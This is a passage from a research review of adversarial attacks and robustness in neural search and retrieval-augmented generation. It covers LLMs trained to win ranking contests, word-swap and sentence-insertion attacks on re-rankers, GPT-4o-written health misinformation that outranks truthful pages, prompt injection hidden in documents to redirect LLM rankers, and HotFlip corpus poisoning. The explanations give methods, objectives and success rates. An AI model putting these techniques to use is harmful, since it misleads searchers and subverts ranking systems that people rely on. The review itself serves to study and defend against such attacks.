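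| Llama | Simulated contest | 24% | 24% | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen | Simulated contest | 33% | 18% | 49% | 16% |

Untrained copies split the wins, which makes even the best of them look weak. The trained Mistral still won over 70% of rounds in games with only one opponent. Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training, and it gained far more from simulated contests than from variants.

The advantage carried over unevenly to other rankers. Mistral won 60% of rounds under the neural ranker it had trained on, but only 27% to 29% under three others. When it trained on a different neural ranker, Contriever, it won 44% to 58% of rounds under rankers it had not trained on, and did best under BM25. Someone who trains a language model to write for a freely available ranker could gain an advantage on a system they cannot inspect, but could not count on it.

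The trained model's wins also stopped reflecting relevance. In the first round, human judges gave its documents an average of 2.73 out of 3 for relevance, against 1.83 for an untrained rival. In round 30 of the contest against untrained copies, the trained model scored 2.23 and the rival 2.30, yet the trained model won 72% of the games and the rival 14%.

Mordo and colleagues also measured how closely a rewritten text agreed with the original. On a scale where the original scores 1, students' documents scored 0.79 and the trained Mistral's scored 0.41. Larger models can do better: an untrained Gemma with 27 billion parameters scored 0.94 and climbed slightly further in the ranking than the trained Mistral. Lists with one trained player were more varied when the training had used simulated contests, but documents became more alike as more trained players joined.

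### Writing for AI answers

Producers now also compete to be cited in AI answers. *GEO* (2024) calls this practice "generative engine optimisation". Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote pages to sound more authoritative, for example, or to include more statistics, citations or unusual words. They reported that such rewriting could make pages more visible, measured by how many words the AI answer devoted to a page. But they rewrote only one of the five pages for each question, so the tests did not include competitors' responses.

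*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations, news, debates and general questions. It measured how much earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. Most methods had little or no effect, even when only one producer used them. Moving a page up the list of documents given to the model helped much more, so ordinary search ranking still matters to producers even when the searcher reads only an AI answer.

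Puerto and colleagues then let more producers adopt the same method, and the gains shrank, partly because producers compete for a fixed set of positions. If an answer cites five pages, their positions always add up to 15, so when all five producers rewrite their pages, the average gain has to be zero. A producer may still feel forced to adopt the method to avoid falling behind. The benchmark leaves out hostile methods, such as hidden instructions to the model, and repeated rounds in which producers learn from each other.

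### Comparison with the theory

The contests support the prediction that producers who see only past rankings will copy winners. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) lists this behaviour in contests between people, between models, and between people and models. The results also fit the argument that competition for one query narrows what pages cover. Raifer and colleagues found that the vocabulary of students' documents became less varied when the students competed for one query and more varied when they competed for three. None of these contests tested Ben Basat and colleagues' more serious prediction, that rare topics disappear, because every game was about a single information need.

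The simulated players in *CSP* changed their documents less and less, whereas the producers in Madmon and colleagues' model often cycled endlessly. Those cycles depend on a penalty for rewriting. The simulated players had instructions to stay close to their original text but faced no penalty for departing from it, so they had little reason to go back. The decline in their changes is therefore weak evidence that real producers would settle.

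Mordo and colleagues also found that the choice of ranking function hardly affected how the contests developed, whereas in the theory it matters a great deal. These results are compatible because the theory's remedies change the rule that the highest-scoring document always ranks first, and all three rankers in the simulator (two neural rankers and BM25) followed that rule.

### From five documents to the open web

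Some evidence suggests that real web pages change in a similar way. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) examined past versions of pages from a large web collection and ranked them for test queries. Pages that rose to first place had become more like the previous winner, as in the student contests. But there was no direct evidence that the pages' authors wanted to rank well for those queries, and pages on the same subject may become more alike for other reasons, such as covering the same news.

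The contests also left out much of what determines a page's rank on the web. Participants could not build links, attract clicks or publish a second page. Every document entered the final ranking, so none had to get past a first-stage search through millions of others. No new competitors joined, whereas profitable queries attract them on the web.

Course credit is a weaker incentive than income. Raifer and colleagues raised the reward for first place halfway through their competition because many students had stopped making real changes. In the later contest of Nachimovsky and colleagues, only 847 of the students' 2,520 submissions were distinct. A shop whose sales depend on its ranking would probably try harder, and could pay for help.

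Nobody in these contests earned anything by deceiving a reader, because the documents had no customers to mislead. The students also had to write for a ranker that penalised keyword stuffing. A fraudster could use the same feedback to copy the winning page almost word for word and change only the telephone number. The two pages would score almost the same on the measures of similarity and relevance used in these studies.

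## Stress tests without an attacker: typing errors, speech and unfamiliar subjects

Search can also fail because the searcher mistypes a word, even when every producer is honest. Researchers measure such failures with stress tests. The results give a baseline for judging attacks, because some of the weakness an attacker exploits may already be present in ordinary use.

### Typing errors

*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gave each word in a query a 20% chance of an error. "Committee" might become "comnittee", where a neighbouring key replaces the second "m", or "comittee", a common misspelling. A six-word query, the average length in MS MARCO, had 1.2 errors on average.

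The metric was mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10), the average score over all queries. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none. The score of a dense retriever based on BERT fell from 0.281 to 0.151. The share of relevant passages that appeared in its first 1,000 results fell from 93% to 74%, and a re-ranker cannot recover the missing ones.

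The damage from a typing error depends on how BERT splits the misspelled word into fragments. BERT splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness". The typo "robustnessd" keeps both fragments and adds a "d", but other errors break the fragments up. Errors in the phrases that a query shares with the relevant passage, typically names, lowered the score to 0.105. Rare words are the hardest to recover because they seldom appear in the training data, and they often carry most of the meaning. For example, "Where was President Lincoln born" can lose "was" without harm, but not "Lincoln".

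### Training on misspelt queries

One remedy is to include misspelt queries in the training data. In the 2022 study, the model trained on either the correct query or a misspelt version, chosen at random with equal probability, which raised the score on misspelt queries to 0.220. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas then added a second training goal that moves the vectors of a query and its misspelt version together and pushes other queries away. That raised the score to 0.228, with no loss on correct queries. Adversarial training, a defence against attacks, works similarly but uses texts that an attack has altered.

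Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, used many misspelt versions at once. A program first generates up to 40 versions of each training query. The model turns the correct query, its misspelt versions and a set of unrelated queries into vectors. For each misspelt version, training then calculates

−log( eˢ / (eˢ + sum of eᵗ over the unrelated queries) )

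where s is the similarity between the correct query and the misspelt version, and t is its similarity to an unrelated query. The last step averages this quantity over all the versions and adjusts the model to reduce the average, alongside the usual training on passages. Suppose there is one unrelated query, with a similarity of 1. A misspelt version with a similarity of 3 contributes 0.13, and one with a similarity of 1 contributes 0.69, so the average is 0.41. The older method picked one version at each step and might have picked the easy one.

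| Training method | Misspelt versions per step | MRR@10, correct queries | MRR@10, misspelt queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| Matching queries to misspelt versions | One | 0.321 | 0.170 |
| The same | Up to 40 | 0.322 | 0.178 |
| Self-teaching | Up to 40, for part of the training | 0.334 | 0.259 |
| The same | Up to 40, throughout | 0.335 | 0.261 |

Using all the versions at once helps only slightly. The paper's largest gain, from 0.140 to 0.213, came from adding misspelt queries to a method that had used none, so it mostly reflects the value of training on them at all. Self-teaching, which *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) combined with other training goals, helped much more. It trains the model to give passages the same scores for a misspelt query as for the correct one, while keeping the misspelt query distinct from similar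 queries. With just one misspelt version per query, it already reached 0.251.

The best model recovered about 63% of the loss, but a program generated the training and test errors. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also tested 60 queries that real people had mistyped. The standard model's nDCG@10 was 0.677 on the corrected queries and 0.264 on the mistyped ones. The best model reached 0.426 on the mistyped queries, recovering about 39% of the loss. Sixty queries is a small sample, but the gap between 63% and 39% suggests that generated errors make the remedy look better than it is.

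### Speech

Speech recognition often replaces a word with another real word, which a spelling checker won't catch. For example, "reading football club" can become "retting football club". *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas, 2022) measures the effect on retrieval, using queries read aloud by a synthetic American voice and transcribed by a speech recogniser. On MS MARCO, the word error rate was 34%. The dense retriever's MRR@10 fell from 0.287 to 0.121, and BM25's fell from 0.187 to 0.070.

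Training the dense retriever on typing errors raised its score only to 0.130, and a stronger method for typing errors reached 0.164. Training on transcribed speech raised it to 0.184. Robustness to one kind of noise therefore only partly transfers to another.

The retriever did much worse with human voices. Four speakers from France, Greece, India and Russia read out 700 questions from Natural Questions. Even after training on synthetic speech, the retriever placed a passage with the answer in the top five for only 30% of them, compared with 55% when the synthetic American voice read the same questions.

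*SpeechDPR* (2024) describes a retriever that works directly from the sound instead of a transcript. The retriever clearly outperformed a transcript-based system once the word error rate passed 40%, which is about the average rate for the four human speakers.

### Scanned documents

A badly scanned document can be missed by every search that should find it until someone corrects the text, while a mistyped query spoils only one search. The Amsterdam group has studied name recognition in scans of historical Dutch documents, but the tests of retrieval from scans come from other groups.

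*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested retrieval on text that optical character recognition (OCR) software had extracted from 8,561 pages of textbooks, contracts, newspapers and other sources. The researchers measured how much of the evidence for each question appeared in the retrieved passages. The score was 70.0 with perfect text, 59.2 with the best software and 40.9 with the worst. Severe recognition errors cut retrieval scores by nearly half for both BM25, which matches words, and a dense retriever, which is meant to match meaning.

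Optical character recognition (OCR) software can also lose the meaning of a document when it reads every letter correctly. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which someone has struck out "ninety (90)" days and written "sixty (60)". The software dropped the strikethrough and produced "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The AI system then attributed the contradiction to "drafting errors" in the contract.

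Across ten OCR systems, average OCR accuracy was 83% on documents whose formatting carries meaning, but the AI system answered only 53% of questions about them correctly. On pages with watermarks, OCR accuracy was 81%, but the AI system answered 90% of questions correctly because the surrounding text usually made up for a few wrong letters. With one of the better OCR systems, formatting losses reduced evidence retrieval by 11 percentage points and correct answers by 41, because the AI system often found the right passage but misread it.

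### Unfamiliar subjects

A neural retriever learns from examples, so it may do badly on subjects those examples don't cover. The 2021 benchmark BEIR exposed this problem by testing retrievers on collections they had not trained on, including medical papers and financial questions. According to Li and colleagues, early BERT-based dense retrievers often did worse on BEIR than BM25, which needs no training.

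That is no longer true on average. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3, which is based on a large language model, had the best BEIR average, 0.65, and even Contriever, a BERT-based model from 2022, beat BM25 with 0.47. Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the test material. All the models did well on Wikipedia collections, and Li and colleagues suggest this is probably because the training data contained so much Wikipedia text.

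Newer benchmarks are harder. BRIGHT includes tasks such as finding the theorem that solves a mathematical problem, and Qwen3 averaged only 0.23 on it. ReasonEmbed, a model trained for such queries, scored 0.38, but it scored only 0.48 on BEIR. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, it scored 0.49, while BM25 scored 0.77. Li and colleagues call this loss of general ability a "specialization tax". On BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of web pages that average over 5,000 words, no model scored above 0.21.

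Li and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate a retriever's ability from the difficulty of each dataset and query. It estimated ReasonEmbed's score on how-to questions at 0.002, which they describe, probably too harshly, as near-complete failure. For online forums and communities, the same method estimated its score at 0.045, although its actual score was at least 0.35 on every such dataset. Quora supplies most of those queries, and ReasonEmbed did poorly there relative to other models, which probably pulled the estimate down.

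### The same question in other words

Typing errors affect the newest retrievers much less than older ones. When Li and colleagues misspelt one keyword in each MS MARCO query, Contriever lost about 42% of its nDCG@10, while three general-purpose retrievers based on large language models lost 6% to 12%. Two models specialised in reasoning lost about 27%. Larger models also lose less. On Natural Questions, the loss was 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 10.1% for the largest.

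Synonyms are a harder problem. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every model's performance on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%. Paraphrasing the whole query lowered it by 13% to 20% there, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, whose questions average 18 words. A longer question probably gives the retriever more information to use when one phrase changes.

Some of these losses come from flaws in the test. The synonym program turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". A paraphrasing program changed "why does king from tekken wear a mask" to "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask", which turns King, the name of a character in the video game Tekken, into a title. People rewording a question would usually preserve its meaning better.

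### Models that write the document's name

In generative retrieval, the model writes out the identifier of a document, such as the title of a Wikipedia page, piece by piece, instead of comparing the query with stored vectors. An index of valid identifiers limits what it can write. *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two such models, CorpusBrain and BART, with BM25 and an early dense retriever called DPR. The score is R-precision, the share of a query's R relevant pages that appear in the top R results.

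| Model | Correct fact-checking queries | Misspelt queries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.1% | 31.8% | 37% |
| DPR | 52.9% | 24.1% | 54% |
| BART | 79.6% | 20.7% | 74% |
| CorpusBrain | 81.4% | 26.0% | 68% |

The generative models had a large lead on correct queries but lost all of it when queries contained spelling errors. Swapping two words reduced CorpusBrain's score to 27.7%, but doesn't affect BM25, which ignores word order. The generative models may be fragile because they write an identifier piece by piece, so a wrong first piece can lead to the wrong page.

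Retrieval also got worse when questions differed from those used in training. On web queries from Natural Questions, CorpusBrain scored 58% after training on similar queries but 33% after training on HotpotQA's multi-step questions. DPR fell less, from 54% to 41%.

Liu and colleagues also held back 40% of Wikipedia pages and added them later. They conclude that generative models handle new pages better than dense retrievers do, but their results are mixed. On queries about the new pages, BART outscored DPR in four of five tasks, but CorpusBrain did so in only two. Both generative models are older than the retrievers based on large language models that Li and colleagues tested, so the comparison leaves open how a current generative system would perform.

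### "A but not B"

Some queries fail even though every word is correct, such as "laptops without a touchscreen". In a simplified example, the first number in a vector represents laptops and the second represents touchscreens. A page about laptops without touchscreens has the vector (1, 0), and a page about touchscreen laptops has (0.7, 0.7). If the query's vector reflects only the subjects mentioned, and not the word "without", it is also (0.7, 0.7). The query then has a cosine similarity of 1 with the touchscreen page and 0.71 with the page the user wants. BM25 has the same problem because it gives pages a higher score for containing "touchscreen".

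A retriever that handled "without" correctly could give the query the vector (0.7, −0.7). The right page would still have a similarity of 0.71, but the wrong one would drop to 0. Learning what to subtract and when is the hard part. Correcting the spelling cannot help with negation or with criminals' slang, in which familiar words have unfamiliar meanings.

Kanoulas writes that current dense retrievers cannot reliably handle negation or queries that combine sets. The Amsterdam group has classified the forms of negation, mapped where neural retrievers fail on them, and proposed ways to build set operations into the vectors. Kanoulas's overview gives no failure rates, so the size of the problem is less clear than for typing errors.

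### Does resistance to noise predict resistance to attack?

Li and colleagues tested the same eight dense retrievers against noisy queries and hostile documents, but did not correlate the two sets of results. On MS MARCO, the two roughly agree. Contriever lost the most performance to typing errors and was the easiest to attack, while the three general-purpose models that lost the least were among the hardest to attack. But one of those three, Linq, was much easier to attack on HotpotQA than DIVER, a reasoning model that had lost far more to typing errors on MS MARCO. Good results on misspelt queries are therefore weak evidence that a retriever will resist attacks.

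Sensitivity to typing errors and vulnerability to attack may both be related to how close together a model's document vectors are. On MS MARCO, models whose document vectors had a higher average cosine similarity lost more performance to typing errors and were easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.91 in each case. That comparison covers only seven models, and the link with attacks was not consistent across datasets.

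Li and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out. Their average similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.14 on a set of financial questions, but the model became no more robust to changes in the query. Crowded vectors may therefore be a sign of poor robustness without causing it. Li and colleagues recommend testing every retriever with at least one spelling change, one rewording and one attack, and reporting each result separately.

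## Experiments that alter documents to fool re-rankers

In these experiments, an attacker tries to raise one document's rank for one query without readers noticing the tampering. The document is already on the short list, so the attack only has to fool the re-ranker. If an edit leaves the text's meaning unchanged, the document's relevance should not change, and any rise in rank is a model error. The edits vary a good deal in how well they preserve meaning.

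### Replacing words with near-synonyms

*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defined the task this way and attacked a BERT-based re-ranker. In this black-box attack, the attacker sees the order of the results but not their scores.

The attacker first trains a substitute for the target, called an imitation model, on the target's rankings of 100 documents for each of thousands of queries. The imitation model starts as a fresh copy of BERT and learns to score the top document above the others, by reducing this quantity:

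max(0, 1 − score of the top document + score of a lower one)

If the imitation model gives the top document 3.0 and a lower-ranked one 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is 0 and the pair no longer affects training.

The attacker then uses the imitation model to calculate how strongly a small change in each word's vector would affect the document's position, and selects the most influential words. The attacker shifts the vectors of these words in the direction that should raise the document in the ranking, and looks for near-synonyms close to the shifted vectors. The attacker tries each replacement on the real target and keeps it only if the document rises. At most 50 words or word fragments can be altered in a full document, and 20 in a passage. The number of synonyms considered for each word is also capped, and the new text must keep a minimum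 similarity to the old one.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 MS MARCO queries. For each query they attacked nine documents, one from each group of ten ranks from 11th to 100th. They compared the method with an old spamming trick, overwriting part of the text with repetitions of the query. An attack counted as a success if the document rose by at least one place.

| Text | Attack | Documents that rose | Words changed |
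|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% |
| Full documents | Repeating the query | 93.1% | 12.8% |
| Short passages | PRADA | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| Short passages | Repeating the query | 99.5% | 24.0% |

Three judges then looked at 360 documents of each kind. They took 85% of PRADA's documents for unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of those with repeated queries. PRADA did less well at preserving meaning, scoring 1.37 on a scale from 0 to 2. In one example, it moved a page about Japan's government from 60th to 35th place, but one of its swaps changed "it awards the vote", a phrase about the constitution, to "he awards the vote".

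The imitation model contributed less than the design suggests. When Wu and colleagues picked the words at random, 86.1% of full documents still rose in the ranking, compared with only 39.6% when they dropped both the near-synonyms and the check against the target. Much of the success probably came from trial and error on the real ranker, which can take 50 queries for a single document.

### Working from a copy of the ranker

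In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) built their attack text using only a copy of the target, a re-ranker called MiniLM. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote the survey.) They trained the copy on pairs of passages from the target's results, with the higher-ranked passage as the right answer. The copy shared 77% of its top ten with the target, which is about as close as a copy can be expected to get, since two models that differed only in their random starting points shared 75%. The copy's earlier training had used Natural Questions rather than the target's training data, so an attacker would not need that data.

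Instead of swapping words, Liu and colleagues put six new ones at the front of a passage. A search program looks for the words that maximise

relevance score + 0.1 × fluency + 0.8 × fit with the passage

Fluency is the log-probability that a language model gives to the words, and fit is BERT's estimate of how likely the words and the passage are to belong together. The attack targeted the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each query. Liu and colleagues also tried the attack without the fluency and fit terms, and separately tried putting the query itself in front of the passage.

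| Added text | Reached top 100, MiniLM | Reached top 100, BERT-Large | Judged normal by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six words, with fluency and fit | 15% | 22% | 70% |
| Six words, relevance score only | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| The query itself | 90% | 91% | 10% |

According to the paper's introduction, the attack lifts nearly 40% of such passages into the top 100, but that figure matches the result for the version without the disguise.

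The attack also worked better when the disguised text was built on a copy of the ranker under attack. Text built on a copy of MiniLM brought 15% of passages into MiniLM's top 100, compared with 6% for text built on a copy of BERT-Large. The difference was small when BERT-Large was the target, with 22% for text built on its own copy and 19% for text built on the copy of MiniLM.

### From phrases to whole sentences

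Most later attacks add text, and *Led to Mislead* describes several of them. Brittle-BERT puts a few chosen words at the start of a document. IDEM generates up to 500 sentences that connect the document to the query and inserts the best one. EMPRA also adds sentences, which it finds by moving in steps from the document's vector towards the query. RL-MARA uses reinforcement learning to combine changes to words, phrases and sentences. Its successor, AttChain, has a language model rewrite stretches of text in several rounds, checking each round against the target.

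The paper's own attack, CRAFT, trains a language model to write a single sentence that raises a passage's rank when inserted into it. To collect training examples, another language model proposes sentences and revises them for up to five rounds based on how the target ranks the altered passages. The sentences may not contain the query or answer it. CRAFT trains first on the successful sentences, then on pairs in which one sentence brought the passage into the top ten and the other just failed to. This preference training, similar to that in *RLRF*, raised the share of mid-ranked passages reaching the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

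*Led to Mislead* also reran most of the earlier attacks, including PAT by Liu and colleagues. The main target was MiniLM, and the last column shows how the altered passages fared with RankZephyr, a re-ranker built on a large language model.

| Attack | From places 51–100 into top 10 | From places 996–1,000 into top 50 | From places 51–100 into RankZephyr's top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
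| PAT | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9% | 23.4% | 0.6% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 34.5% | 9.6% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 40.8% | 13.5% |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 70.5% | 19.0% |

PRADA's success depends heavily on how success is defined. In the rerun, 60% of its mid-ranked passages rose, and the average gain across all mid-ranked passages was 13 places, but hardly any reached the first page of results. CRAFT's lead over EMPRA in the first column is too small to be statistically significant. CRAFT has clearer advantages with the lowest-ranked passages and in text quality. Software rated its text as natural as the originals, but no human judges checked this.

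For more than half of CRAFT's 200 test queries, the first stage had failed to produce strong enough training examples, so the test was harder than a random sample would have been. On two other sets of queries, about 80% of mid-ranked passages reached the top ten. However, the test procedure tries several sentences and positions on the target and keeps the best, even though the paper says the trained model needs no further access to the target. Results on rankers that CRAFT had not trained against are therefore a better guide to what an outsider could achieve. Two other re-rankers of the same general type put 43% of the mid-ranked passages in the top ten, and a small Qwen3 embedding model put 28% there.

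Some passages are hard to promote because they have nothing to do with the query. For a question about the length of a day on Venus, one target passage gave processing times for disability hearings, and adding a sentence about Venus failed to promote it. In a sample of 100 failures among the lowest-ranked passages, a language model attributed 67 to mismatched topics. Among mid-ranked passages, the most common reason, in 40 of 100 cases, was that the added sentence repeated what the passage already said.

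### False health advice

An attacker who has no suitable document can have a language model write one. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP). The model receives a few harmful documents as examples and writes a new one for the target question. The examples can come from the same question or from unrelated ones.

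The questions came from the 2020 and 2021 health misinformation tracks of TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations. One of them was "Can vitamin D cure COVID-19?" TREC's assessors had judged documents for relevance, correctness and credibility. Bigdeli and colleagues used 22 questions from the first year and 27 from the second, each with up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents. They scored each new document by the share of helpful documents it outranked, so a fake that outranks nine out of ten scores 90%.

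With GPT-4o as the writer and examples from unrelated questions, the average was about 90% across four rankers: MonoBERT, monoT5 and two of OpenAI's embedding models. Rewriting or paraphrasing an existing harmful document often scored below 50%. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o only the question and the false position to defend, did about as well as the one with examples and reached 99.2% on one ranker, so the examples were not what made the fakes rank well.

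The examples mainly helped the fake documents pass as harmless. GPT-4o both wrote the fakes and checked them for signs of manipulation. Among the 2021 documents, it passed 94% of those written with unrelated examples, compared with 83% of those written with the simpler method.

A fake document can also outrank a truthful one without making the false claim. Only 68% of the 2020 documents that GPT-4o wrote from unrelated examples took the intended false position, compared with 31% of those written by a DeepSeek model. Of the DeepSeek documents, 98% passed the manipulation check, probably in part because most of them did not argue for the false claim. The study also has no truthful documents by the same models for comparison, so the rankers may simply prefer text written for a particular question over a general news article, whether or not the text is true. The danger to patients is the same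 either way, and it extends to AI answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) uses FSAP documents to test how language models answer health questions.

### Which opinions come first

Chen, Liu and Liu (2024), in *Research on the Reliability and Fairness of Opinion Retrieval in Public Topics*, tried to change the balance of a whole page of results. They used news articles that supported or opposed the claim in a headline. A BERT model sorted the articles by side with 97% accuracy, and the attack then added ten words to the front of each article on the chosen side. Using PAT and full access to the ranker, they increased the opposing articles' share of the top five from 30% to 76%. When they promoted the supporting side instead, its share rose from 44% to 80%.

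Chen and colleagues treat reliability and fairness together because the same edit damages both. They call a system reliable if it gives stable and correct results even when its input is abnormal, and fair if it gives groups of documents, here opinions on different sides, an equal opportunity to be seen. nDCG@10 can also fail to detect unfairness, because articles on both sides can be equally relevant.

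Equal opportunity is a questionable standard for factual claims, however, since it would give a falsehood as much attention as its correction. Chen and colleagues suggest first selecting documents by relevance, then using their stance to rank all sides as high as possible. They acknowledge that the results would then depend on how reliably a model detects stance.

The attack also requires someone to edit all the articles on one side, which come from different news organisations. Few people could do that, although someone who runs a network of websites could try something similar. The evidence that readers change their minds is also weak. Five doctoral students read the original results on two topics, five others read the manipulated ones, and both groups rated the topics' credibility from 1 to 9. The average was 5.8 for the original results and 6.4 for the manipulated ones on one topic, and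 4.8 and 8.2 on the other. With groups this small, one or two unusual readers could produce much of the difference.

### Instructions to the ranker

A re-ranker built on a language model has another weakness, because it receives its instructions and the documents as one text. monoT5, for example, places the query and the document in a fixed template with labels such as "Query" and "Document", then predicts a word that stands for relevant or not relevant. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* that they could easily manipulate the scores by adding such words to documents. The added words did not affect BM25. They had a smaller effect on re-rankers that use no such template, so confusion between instructions and content cannot be the whole explanation.

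*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines full instructions placed inside a document. Some are meant to replace the ranker's task, and others to change its criteria for choosing between documents. The study reproduces earlier findings that even simple instructions of this kind can significantly alter a ranking, then extends them to more model families and subject areas. It covers rankers that compare two documents at a time, order a whole list, or pick the best document from a small set. It also measures the instruction's success separately from the drop in nDCG@10.

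Adding instructions to the ranker appeals to attackers because the same words can work for many queries, whereas PRADA and CRAFT tailor their edits to one. Anyone who sees such an instruction will recognise it as manipulation, but an attacker can hide it in web page text that the browser does not display.

### Must an attack be unnoticeable?

Wu and colleagues and *Led to Mislead* both require an attack to escape notice. One reason is that spam filters catch query text repeated in a page much more often than disguised edits. Another is that, with no limit on the changes, an attacker could turn the page into a good answer to the query, and its higher rank would then be correct. CRAFT may also make a passage slightly more relevant by adding a sentence on the query's topic, but its ban on answering the query keeps that effect small.

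Requiring attacks to be disguised can make a ranker look much safer than it is. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the disguised words brought 15% to 22% of passages into the top 100, while the plain query brought about 90%. They expect the plain query to work less well on commercial search engines trained on large query logs, but they did not test one. A search service without a good spam filter is exposed to the plain-query attack.

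Whether an edit is noticeable also depends on how it is checked. Wu and colleagues' judges found PRADA's altered documents almost as normal as the originals. When *Led to Mislead* reran the attack on passages, grammar software found about four times as many problems in the altered passages as in the originals. Natural-sounding text can also be more effective than nonsense. In Chen and colleagues' study, one attack method barely moved the opposing articles when it produced nonsense, but brought their share of the top five to 74% when it had to produce fluent text.

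The requirement makes much more sense for a list of links, where a person has to open the page and trust it, than for RAG, where a language model reads the documents. *Led to Mislead* reports that attacks on RAG commonly add the query itself to the hostile document. A test that leaves out the plain query is therefore weak evidence of how safe a ranker is in such a system.

Even to human readers, a plain query would probably look less suspicious in practice than it did in the tests. Liu and colleagues' judges saw the query in front of passages on unrelated subjects, and that mismatch made it easy to spot. A fraudster targeting people who search for a bank's telephone number would put that query at the top of a page about the bank, where it would look like an ordinary heading.

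## Experiments that add hostile documents to a corpus

Corpus poisoning adds documents to attack the first stage of search, often for queries the attacker has never seen. The attacks on re-rankers, by contrast, changed one document to raise its rank for one query. Results of corpus poisoning vary widely. With one older retriever, a single document added to 2.7 million appeared in the top 20 for about 80% of test queries. With one recent retriever, none of 50 added documents appeared in the top 20 for any test query.

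### Why one document can appear for many queries

A document whose vector lies in the middle of a group of query vectors is fairly close to all of them. For example, four questions about the same bank might have the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). The first number stands for the bank, and the other two for what the searcher wants to know about it. Suppose four honest pages each answer one question perfectly, so each has the same vector as its question. The four question vectors average to (0.8, 0, 0), and the attacker writes a page whose vector, (1, 0, 0), points in the same direction. The table gives the cosine similarities.

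| Page | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers question 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Answers question 2 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Answers question 3 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Answers question 4 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Hostile page | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The hostile page ranks second for every question. Real pages rarely match a question perfectly, though, and if the right page scored only 0.75, the hostile page would rank first.

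The attack gets easier when the query vectors lie closer together. If the first number in each query vector were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the hostile page would score 0.95 on every question, and an honest page would need a higher score to outrank it. The attack also gets easier when the retriever uses the dot product, which multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds the results without dividing by the vectors' lengths. A hostile page at (2, 0, 0) still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each question, but its dot product is 1.6, higher than that of any honest page.

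If the queries have little in common, their embeddings average close to zero and no single document can be near them all. Attackers therefore group similar sample queries into clusters and write one document for each cluster.

### From a vector to a text

The attacker can calculate the ideal vector but has to publish words. HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers, finds suitable words by replacing one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Like PRADA, it uses the gradient, which shows how small changes in a token's vector affect the document's similarity to the queries. HotFlip calculates the gradient on the target itself rather than on a copy. Suppose raising the first number in the token's vector by 1 would add 0.05 to the similarity, and raising the second by 1 would subtract 0.02. A replacement token whose first number is 2 higher and whose second is 1 higher should then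 add 2 × 0.05 − 0.02, or 0.08. The same calculation quickly estimates the effect of substituting any token in the vocabulary.

The estimate is rough because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. The program therefore tests the most promising replacements on the retriever, keeps the best one if it helps, and moves to another position. After thousands of rounds, the text is usually gibberish.

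In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to search. They made one 50-token text for each cluster of training queries, then tested the texts on other queries from the same dataset. They counted an attack on a query as successful if at least one hostile text reached the top 20. The corpora were the 2.7 million Wikipedia passages of Natural Questions and the 8.8 million web passages of MS MARCO.

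Against Contriever, which uses the dot product, a single hostile text succeeded on 84% of Natural Questions queries and 75% of MS MARCO queries. Fifty texts, equal to 0.002% of the Natural Questions corpus and 0.0006% of the MS MARCO corpus, succeeded on about 99% of queries in both. DPR was much more resistant. Against the version trained on Natural Questions, fifty texts succeeded on 19% of that dataset's queries, and a single text succeeded on none.

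### The Amsterdam reproduction

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original program and then wrote a faster one. The original calculates a gradient for every pair of query and hostile text. The faster version averages the query vectors first, so it needs only one gradient per step. For dot products, the goal stays the same:

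average of (q · p) over all queries q = (average of all q) · p

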